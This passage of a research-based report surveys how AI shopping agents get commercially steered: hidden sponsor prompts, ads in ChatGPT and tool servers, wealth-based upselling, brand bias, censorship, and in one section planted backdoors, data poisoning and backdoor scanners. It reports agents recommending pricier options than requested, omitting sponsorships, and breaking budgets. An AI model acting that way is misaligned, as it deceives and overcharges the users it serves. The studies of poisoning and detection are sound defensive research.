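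This protection depends on who runs the harness, not on where the model runs. Someone who connects Hermes Agent to a cloud model also gets it, provided the model's host adds no instructions. Perplexity's Portable Computer runs its model on the user's machine, but Perplexity supplies the harness and could in principle add an instruction about sponsors. Whoever controls the harness can also influence which services the agent uses. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a 2026 paper, warns that an agent could search Expedia instead of Booking.com for commercial reasons without the user noticing.

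A model running on the user's own hardware can be instructed to favour a company just as a hosted one can. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, will favour an airline if anyone adds that request to its instructions. The developer of an OpenClaw skill could add a line favouring a particular shop to the skill's files, and an update to the harness could add one too. Users can read these files, and a search for words such as "partner", "preferred" and "sponsor" would find the more obvious attempts.

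### Advertising in ChatGPT

Researchers wrote the prompts in both studies, so the results show how models respond to a hidden sponsor but not whether any company uses such prompts. Companies also have a reason to be careful because, as Wu and colleagues point out, people who get bad recommendations may stop trusting the whole product. Sponsors could also steer models in ways that these studies didn't test, such as through training.

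Real advertising in AI products has so far taken a different form. Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). OpenAI announced its own test in January 2026 (Goldman, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, 2026). The test began in the United States on 9 February and later expanded to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It covered logged-in adults on the free plan and Go, a cheap paid plan, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see users' chats.

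Outside audits support part of this. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, found the advertiser among the answer's sources in fewer than 4% of cases. The study covered more than 50,000 commercial prompts, and every ad it found appeared below the answer, according to Search Engine Land. In the experiments, by contrast, the answer itself recommended the sponsor's flight.

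The audits also found that about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the user's question. Ads appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI's rules for the original test excluded ads near health topics. OpenAI may have changed the rules since then, or its filter may have missed these prompts.

Another audit used 91 simulated accounts and found that ChatGPT was more likely to show ads to lower-income users, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In the flight experiments, the models steered wealthier users more. These results don't conflict, because the audit measured who saw separate ads, while the experiments measured what the models recommended.

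Separating ads from answers matters because people are bad at spotting ads inside an answer. Participants in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) often failed to recognise them, even when the answer included a disclosure. People also act on such recommendations. In two experiments with 2,012 people, reported in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to select them than an ordinary search page did. When the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the book, they found no significant difference between the groups in how many people kept it. The persuasion changed what people chose, but it is less clear that it left them worse off. The stakes were also small, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a flight that costs $750 too much.

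An audit of where ads appear can't detect a slight bias in the answers themselves. Outsiders can check for one by comparing many answers to similar questions, so *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is a little too pessimistic when it argues that users can't check without access to OpenAI's training data and methods. But the company can change the model during such a test, and it controls the instructions that the testers can't see.

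The test is easier with a local model. A user can give the model the same two flights a few hundred times, swap the airlines' names in half of the trials, and see whether its choice follows the price or the name. If the choice follows the name when the prompt contains no sponsor, the bias probably comes from training, and running the model at home has not removed that bias.

### Paid results in what the agent reads

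Even when the user writes the agent's entire prompt, sellers can pay for a better position in the lists the agent reads. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated shop that put favoured products near the top of the search results and labelled them as sponsored. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time without these placements and 63.3% of the time with them. When one test moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, the agent bought it in 48 of 60 attempts, up from none in 60. The agent could have sorted or filtered the results to get around the placement.

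*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) studied 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that agents looked at more products than human shoppers do. A product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little, so more reasoning may help, but people with slow computers have good reason to keep it short. As a defence that needs less computation, the harness can sort the results by total price, or shuffle them, before passing them to the model.

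Paid results can also reach the agent through its tool servers. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues tried to contact 332,130 public server addresses in November 2026. Of these, 101,363 let them connect and list the available tools without logging in. The researchers searched the servers' descriptions for signs of advertising and sent test queries to tools that only read data. They found evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 servers (0.57%). For 226 of the 579, ads appeared in the results an agent would read.

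The researchers also found ads in tools that run on the user's own machine, but only in 52 of 122,656 downloadable packages. Nearly all of the 52 contained the developer's own affiliate code, which earns the developer a commission when the user buys through a product link. Some packages, for example, add an Amazon tag to these links. The commission gives the developer a reason to change which products appear or in what order, but the tag doesn't prove that the developer did so.

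These counts are a lower bound. The researchers could not test another 159,724 addresses because they required a login. A server can also sell a higher position without using a special link or label, which would be very hard to detect from outside. If a search service left out the $410 fare because another airline paid it more, the omission would not count as an ad in this study.

Advertising on tool servers is still rare, but the servers that do it disclose little. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five elements taken from American and European guidance on advertising.

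| What the ad disclosed to the agent | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from the unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |

Of the ads, 42.2% had none of the five. 64.9% of the links hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the server operator's own site, so an agent would have to open the link to find out which shop it leads to. Common ad-blocking lists don't help much. The main one matched only 4.5% of the ad links.

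Many of these servers adapted their ads to the question. Repeating a query returned almost the same ads, but changing the topic or adding an intention to buy replaced a large share of them. The disclosure for each tool stayed the same.

### A label for each paid result

A disclosure that reaches the agent may not reach the user. The label is ordinary text in the model's input, so the model can omit it from its answer, as most models did with sponsorships in the flight experiments.

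Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that MCP, the standard through which agents connect to tool servers, give each paid result a label in separate data fields. For a flight, the label might contain:

- Sponsored: yes
- Advertiser: the airline's name
- Reason shown: the user searched for Lisbon on Friday
- Commercial relationship: the search service earns an 8% commission
- Link destination: the airline's booking page

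The harness could read these fields and show them beside the flight regardless of what the model writes. The proposal changes MCP itself because a rule for advertising networks would miss many of the ads. Server operators inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers, and the researchers often couldn't identify who had inserted the ads on the others.

The label would be most useful to someone who controls the harness. They could have it show every label, move paid results to the end of the list, or leave those results out. A platform company could ignore the labels in its own agent unless the law required it to display them.

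Labels can also influence the agent's choice. Pouryousef and colleagues cite two studies in which agents were less likely to pick a product marked "Sponsored". They also cite a second paper by Wadi and Ma, *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), in which this effect was weaker when the system prompt said the agent worked for a booking platform. So a company may be able to make its agent pick sponsored products more often just by telling it whom it works for. A user who writes the prompt can avoid this.

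This aversion seems to conflict with *CAVEAT*, where the agent bought more products from labelled slots. But those slots were also near the top of the list, and the benefit of a high position may have outweighed the effect of the label.

If agents do avoid labelled products, an operator who labels ads honestly will lose sales to one who doesn't. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that harnesses and server directories check the labels against the links, since an affiliate code on a result marked as unpaid would expose a false label. That check can't detect a payment that doesn't show in the link, or a cheaper fare that the server never returned. To find the missing fare, the agent has to search a second service that doesn't take money from the airline that pays the first.

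## Agents that steer by the user's wealth without being told to

A user who writes the agent's instructions can leave sponsors out of them, but the model may still choose according to how wealthy the user seems. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) sent 13 models the same shopping requests on behalf of richer and poorer users, without telling the models to favour any seller. Most of the models recommended more expensive options to the richer users.

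### The same request from 32 users

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex. Each user's profile had five attributes, with two possible values for each:

- Finances: high net worth, or living from paycheck to paycheck
- Job: senior professional, or hourly or entry-level worker
- Health: no chronic condition, or at least one
- Life events: stable, or recently disrupted
- Neighbourhood: high-income, or low-income

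There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of these values, and each occurs once. The 16 users with a high net worth therefore have the same mix of jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods as the 16 poor ones.

The agents chose from three fixed catalogues of 200 options: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance for one person in Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month), and PhD programs in computer science (from a net cost of $61,000 a year to a net income of $20,000). For each request, the agent searched the catalogue and recommended five options. The user made an open request ("Find me a flight"), asked for the cheapest option, asked for the best, or set a limit such as "Under $200". Each of these four requests was paired with each of five reasons that reveal nothing about wealth, such as "I need to make a decision soon", for a total of 20 versions.

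There were also 14 conditions of access to the user's data. In one, the agent knew nothing about the user, and in another the whole profile was in the system prompt. In six, the agent could look up attributes with a tool, either all five or all but one. In the remaining six it had an inbox of ten emails, two about each attribute, and could open none, two, four, six, eight or all of them. Leaving out the condition without user data, the experiment comes to

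32 users × 20 requests × 13 conditions × 13 models × 3 catalogues = 324,480 trials

A few hundred trials without user data bring the total to about 325,000. The main measure is a gap in price:

gap = mean price recommended to wealthy users − mean price recommended to poor users

"Wealthy" and "poor" refer only to the finances attribute, and the price in each trial is the mean price of the five recommended items. Every user saw the same catalogue at the same prices, so a price gap can come only from what the agent picks.

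### Cloud and local models compared

The next table gives the gaps, averaged over the four kinds of request, when the agent could look up the whole profile. The last column shows how often the agent looked up the user's finances, though no request required it.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programs, per year | Looked up finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 | 100% |
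| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 | 97.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 | 87.1% |
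| Qwen3.5-35B (local) | $141 | $133 | $3,827 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (local) | $138 | $195 | $2,872 | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B (local) | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 | 30.2% |

The dashes mark five results that the researchers left out because too many recommendations were not in the catalogue. Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy users in every catalogue with reliable results.

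Running the model locally made no clear difference. Qwen3.5-9B, the laptop model from the OpenJarvis tests, had a larger gap on flights than GPT-5 and a larger gap on insurance than Claude Sonnet 5. Running a larger model on a bigger home computer wouldn't have helped much either, since the 35-billion-parameter model had almost the same gap on flights.

Qwen3.5-2B had almost no gap on flights or insurance, mainly because it looked up the user's finances in only 30.2% of trials. An agent that doesn't know whether its user is rich can't treat rich users differently. The missed lookups don't explain everything, though. If the model had used the data as the 9-billion-parameter model did, its gap on flights would still have been about

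$138 × 30.2 ÷ 95.3 ≈ $44

The model's gap was also only $12 when the whole profile was in its prompt, so it had nothing to look up. It seems to have trouble both finding and using personal data, so it would probably overlook a preference for direct flights too.

GPT-5-nano usually looked up the user's finances, but its gap on flights was only $13. Priyanshu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can avoid steering by wealth. However, the gap rose to $64 when the profile was in the prompt.

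Personal data mostly raised the prices that wealthy users saw. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with access to personal data recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more and poor users flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the difference was $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poor users, though the latter is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

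An agent asked for "a flight" has room to guess how much comfort the user wants, but not if the user asks for the cheapest one. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was $208, compared with $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These averages cover five flights, so a small gap may be harmless. An agent that lists the four cheapest flights and adds one comfortable alternative for $100 more creates a gap of $20. A single alternative can't explain Gemini's result, because swapping one flight adds at most

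($883 − $91) ÷ 5 ≈ $158

to the average. Gemini must often have put several expensive flights on a wealthy user's list. The models rarely disclosed that they had weighed the price against anything else. In one example, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. An agent without personal data returned a $91 economy ticket, while an agent that had found three emails about the user's finances recommended a $601 business-class seat.

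A numerical limit reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. With "Under $200", the gap came close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model with a profile interprets "cheapest" as cheap for that person, whereas $200 is the same amount for everyone. The improvement is also partly arithmetic, since the gap can't exceed $109 when all the flights cost between $91 and $200.

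To set a useful limit, the user has to know roughly what the flight should cost. Someone who controls the harness could have it search once without any personal data and use the lowest suitable fare as the agent's limit.

### Why hiding one attribute often failed

Many people would try to prevent this steering by hiding some of their data. The researchers hid one attribute at a time and left the other four available. The table shows the effect on three of the gaps.

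| Hidden attribute | Claude Opus 4.8, flights | Qwen3.5-9B, flights | GPT-5.5, insurance per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $198 | $138 | $122 |
| Job | $224 | $153 | $171 |
| Health | $176 | $135 | $126 |
| Life events | $214 | $136 | $124 |
| Neighbourhood | $214 | $150 | $131 |
| Finances | $4 | −$5 | −$14 |

Hiding the job didn't help because the agent could still read the user's finances. It could even widen the gap. Half of the wealthy users had an hourly or entry-level job, which made them look less rich, and with the job hidden the agent saw only the clearer signs of wealth. For GPT-5.5 the gap on insurance grew by 40%. (The paper gives $151 for this case in one place, but a 40% rise from $122 fits the $171 in its full results.)

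Hiding users' finances from the agent closed the gap almost completely, but the experiment's design guaranteed this result. Wealthy and poor users had the same mix of jobs and neighbourhoods, so an agent that couldn't see their finances couldn't tell the two groups apart. It might still have recommended more expensive flights to executives than to hourly workers, but comparing wealthy and poor users wouldn't have revealed this. Outside the experiment, an agent can infer a lot about a person's wealth from their job and address, so hiding only their bank statements would protect them less than these results suggest.

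The inbox tests show that agents can work out wealth from ordinary text. Rich and poor users received emails with the same subject lines but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", the rich user's email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and the poor user's an income of $31,400. Agents that saw only the subject lines had no significant gap between rich and poor users. With all ten emails available, the gap on flights was $59 for Claude Opus 4.8, $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $17 for Qwen3.5-9B.

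The gap sometimes grew when the agents could open fewer emails. With only two, it rose to $248 for Opus and $175 for Gemini. Gemini opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials, and reading the other eight would have diluted the impression those two gave of the user's wealth. Qwen3.5-9B had no gap with two emails, but the local 35-billion-parameter model had an $80 gap.

It therefore seems safer to keep the whole inbox away from the agent that compares prices. The split between a reader agent and a search agent, which limits prompt injection, also keeps the inbox away from the search agent. Users can set this up themselves if they control the harness, but in a cloud product the vendor has to offer it.

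Personal details other than wealth also affect unrelated tasks. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents' stored memories of their users changed what the agents filled in when they called tools, and raised the rate of flattery from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) now tests whether an agent can leave personal details out of an answer that doesn't need them.

### Whether this is good personalization

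Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap doesn't by itself show that anyone was worse off. Wealthy users got more direct flights and better cabins, and poor users got more PhD programs with full funding. A surgeon may gladly pay $150 to avoid a four-hour layover, and a human travel agent might guess that from the surgeon's job.

Much of Claude Opus 4.8's steering is compatible with this reading. Its $198 gap is an average over four kinds of request, and it steered little in the two where users asked for the cheapest flight or set a limit. Its gap was therefore probably well above $198 in the other two, where users had not asked for a low price.

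That reading doesn't fit Gemini's $208 gap, because those users had said what they wanted. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, argues in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal". The researchers also object that using an email about a pension to choose a flight violates contextual integrity, even if the user benefits. This objection is less convincing for a fully local agent, because nobody new sees the email.

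The insurance results also count against the reading. The agents tended to recommend plans with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) to wealthy users. But someone with large savings can pay a $5,000 hospital bill, and so needs such a plan less than someone living paycheck to paycheck. The models seem to have matched expensive products to rich people regardless of what the products were for.

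Wealth is weak evidence of taste anyway. Old bookings show what a person has actually paid extra for, and a tax return doesn't.

The study has several limits. The invented users were either clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably makes the steering look stronger than it would be across ordinary incomes. Results can also depend on how a test signals who the user is. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed the size and even the direction of measured differences. The catalogues were American, each conversation consisted of a single request, and the researchers recorded prices, not whether users would have been satisfied. OpenAI says the version of ChatGPT tested differs from its shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy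 users, study finds*.

For someone with a self-hosted agent, the most important omission concerns the system prompt. The researchers kept it neutral and never told an agent to ignore its user's wealth. A line such as "Don't consider my finances when you compare prices" might solve the problem, but nobody knows yet. A local user can find out by giving the model two invented profiles, one rich and one poor, and repeating the same request. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reported results imply that prices vary with a standard deviation of about $194, so an 80% chance of detecting a $138 gap requires about

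2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 194² ÷ 138² ≈ 31 runs with each profile

In the OpenJarvis tests, the Mac Mini took nine minutes for a long query. Even at that speed, all 62 runs would take just over nine hours. The user could then add the line to the prompt and repeat the test the next night.

### Tastes and censorship in the weights

Nobody has shown that a company trained its model to steer by wealth. Different companies trained the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, but the models steered largely the same users toward the expensive options, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. They may have learned from similar training data to associate rich people with expensive things. Replacing one company's model with another's is therefore unlikely to help.

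Brand preferences are similarly widespread. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models usually answered Delta when asked to name an airline, but most often chose Singapore Airlines when asked for a recommendation and then a final pick. The most common final pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

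Parikh traced this shift through three open-source training projects that publish the model after each stage. The shift came mainly from preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better. That stage raised the probability of the picked brand by 11 to 24 percentage points. The preference data contained almost no brands. Among 260,000 pairs of answers in one project, the better answer named the picked brand three times, so someone searching that data for paid placements would have found nothing suspicious.

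He suspects that the preferences come from the AI models that judged which answers were better. In one project that used GPT-4o as the judge, training moved the new model's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. An open-weight model can therefore pick up preferences from another company's model. The questions were short and included no prices, so the results don't show how strongly these preferences would affect a comparison of two fares.

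Companies' models favoured their own AI assistants. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. The pattern didn't extend to other products. For example, Google's models recommended Chrome less often than other companies' models did. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) found that GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and culture, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced, so a Chinese model isn't necessarily more biased for shopping.

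Chinese models carry political censorship in their weights, so it remains when they run on a laptop abroad. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had the information. After further training on honest answers to unrelated questions, the smaller model gave 73% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question, up from 26%. None of the methods tested removed all the false answers.

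A user who checks for this in English may miss it. NIST, the US standards agency, found the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Chinese companies' models also differ. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) put 32 political questions to each model in Chinese. Government propaganda appeared in 94% of Qwen's answers but in none from GLM, another Chinese model, which answered 88% of the questions accurately.

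This will seldom affect an agent booking a flight to Lisbon, but it could affect one that summarises the news. It can also affect tasks that aren't political. Just Security reports that, in tests by the security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. The censored model judged accuracy almost as well as an uncensored one.

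### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Testing can reveal a slant that appears in ordinary answers, but a backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a particular word or situation. An attacker could in principle train a model to recommend one airline whenever the user mentions a wedding. American officials worry about backdoors in Chinese models, but nobody had produced solid evidence of one by July 2026, according to Albergotti's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026).

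Researchers have planted backdoors to see how they work. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless data can strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. Another copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

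Their explanation is that two things always occur together in the 5,000 poisoned examples: the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. Training links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, so the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The ordinary lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

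L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76. The formula doesn't explain why a much larger number of poisoned examples can sometimes work on their own, and Clarke and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

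The finding matters to people who train adapters at home because the experiments used adapters on small open-weight models. If someone trains a model on a downloaded set of sample email replies, they may see nothing wrong. But if they then mix the set with their own replies, their data could supply the contrast that activates a backdoor. Unrelated data is less dangerous. When general instructions replaced the ordinary lists, the German answers disappeared. Clarke and colleagues also cite an experiment that planted a political bias in Qwen3.5-9B by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 training examples.

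### How far a user can check

Asking the model questions is unlikely to expose a backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models to secretly favour a particular person. Black-box tests missed this unless the tester knew whom the model favoured, but inspecting the training data revealed it. Users of Qwen3.8-27B can't make that check because they don't have its training data.

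They do have the weights, which users of a closed cloud model lack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses them. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It looks for recurring phrases, then tests whether any of them changes the model's internal behaviour in the way a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

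Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, about half the size of Qwen3.8-27B, and warns that it works less well when the triggered response varies. Responses biased towards one airline would vary with every request. The scanner also depends on the model leaking the right fragments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on its own backdoor, and only one of 512 outputs was related to it.

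Other methods examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but the models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector for downloaded adapters. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones without error on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, but they trained it on known examples of both, so it may miss new kinds of attack.

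The source of the file also matters. Many people run a compressed or modified copy made by someone other than the original developer, and anyone who trains a copy further can add a backdoor. Downloading from the developer or a well-known publisher reduces that risk, but the original could already contain a backdoor.

If every scan misses a backdoor, the harness can still show the user the complete list of fares next to the model's recommendation. The user can then see any cheaper fare that the model left out, which a confirmation before payment won't reveal.

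## What a weaker agent costs its user in negotiation

Many prices are negotiable, including those of used bikes, cars and internet plans, though an agent booking a flight has little to haggle over because airlines post their fares. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. If the other side also has an agent, a user's small private model may be bargaining against a much stronger one.

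### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic tested unequal bargaining with real belongings. It gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their answers went into the system prompts of their Claude agents, which spent a week posting listings, making offers and closing deals in the company's Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to 19 ping-pong balls. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

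In that market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets with the same people and goods, but nobody carried out the deals. One used only Opus. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus, and nobody knew who had which model.

Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user 12% to 13% of a typical price. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

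Buyers represented by Haiku paid sellers represented by Opus $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when Opus represented both sides. This $5.55 gap is larger than the $2.45 estimate, probably because the two groups traded different items. Even $2.45 could be too high, since the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding bargains.

The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku ones. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would be statistically significant, so some may well have noticed. But they could compare the results of all four markets side by side, which someone with a single agent at home can't do.

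Telling an agent to haggle hard didn't help. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had started with higher asking prices, and buyers who did so paid no less. These were colleagues trading in a friendly market, and one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. A merchant's agent would probably push harder.

### Nine models and a Toyota Camry

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales between merchants and consumers. They collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes) and tested nine models on 50 of them. Each model bargained against all nine, as buyer and as seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget was 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and wholesale, the wholesale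 price, or 80% of the wholesale price. At the lowest budget, the buyer should walk away.

The main measure is the share of the retail price that the buyer saves:

price reduction rate = (retail price − agreed price) ÷ retail price

One of the products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596. If the agents agree on $25,000, the rate is

($26,995 − $25,000) ÷ $26,995 ≈ 7.4%

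The seller can go up to 20% before it loses money.

The price depended mostly on the seller's model, which a buyer can't choose. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the rate by up to 14.9 percentage points, or about $4,000 on the Camry. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the rate by at most 2.6 points, or about $700.

The next table shows how three weaker models did against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest in the test. It covers the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pair of models.

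| Model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Discount it won as buyer | Discount it gave as seller |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |

In dollars, the weaker buyers paid 1.1% to 2.2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while the weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. Homes dominate these figures, because the average payment was $1.4 million. Still, a small model looks like a bigger handicap for someone selling a car than for someone buying one. Project Deal found no such difference between buyers and sellers.

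### Broken budgets and overpayment

Some of the agents also broke their users' explicit limits. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above its budget in 11.8% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so the problem would most hurt people with little money. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B accepted less than the wholesale price in 7.9% of negotiations. As a buyer, it was also the most likely to keep haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named its lowest price.

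Buyers with large budgets made a different mistake: several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it. The average price reduction was nearly 9 points lower with the most generous budget than with the tightest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer who can't afford the retail price gets either a large discount or no deal. But Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford.

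### Newer models

The gap between weaker and stronger agents persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine such models. Models in the weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did.

The split of the gains depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, so a capable open-weight model can still be a poor seller. The split depended even more on how patient the agents were instructed to be. However, each agent knew how patient the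 other was, and a real seller wouldn't know that about the buyer.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models as buyers bargaining with simulated suppliers. Accepting the opening quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.811, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did worst with 0.596. The choice of buyer model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's behaviour. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, who varied the seller's model and not just its style.

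The clearest test of buyers that might run at home comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They scored each deal by how much of the available saving the buyer captured:

score = (budget − agreed price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost)

If the budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 scores 0.75. No deal scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1. The seller in these tests was an untrained Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

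| Buyer | Average score | Share of the saving, when there was a deal | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained to bargain | 0.77 | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 44% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 0.12 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 24% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.11 | 9% | 6.5% |

With a budget of $56 for one item, the untrained Qwen3-30B opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn. The trained version opened at $10 and paid $30. It had learned by trial and error from the same score. At first it made offers so low that sellers walked away, but later it learned to keep them talking. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained model scored 0.41 as the buyer, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 in that role. However, the trained model closed fewer deals (75% against 91%).

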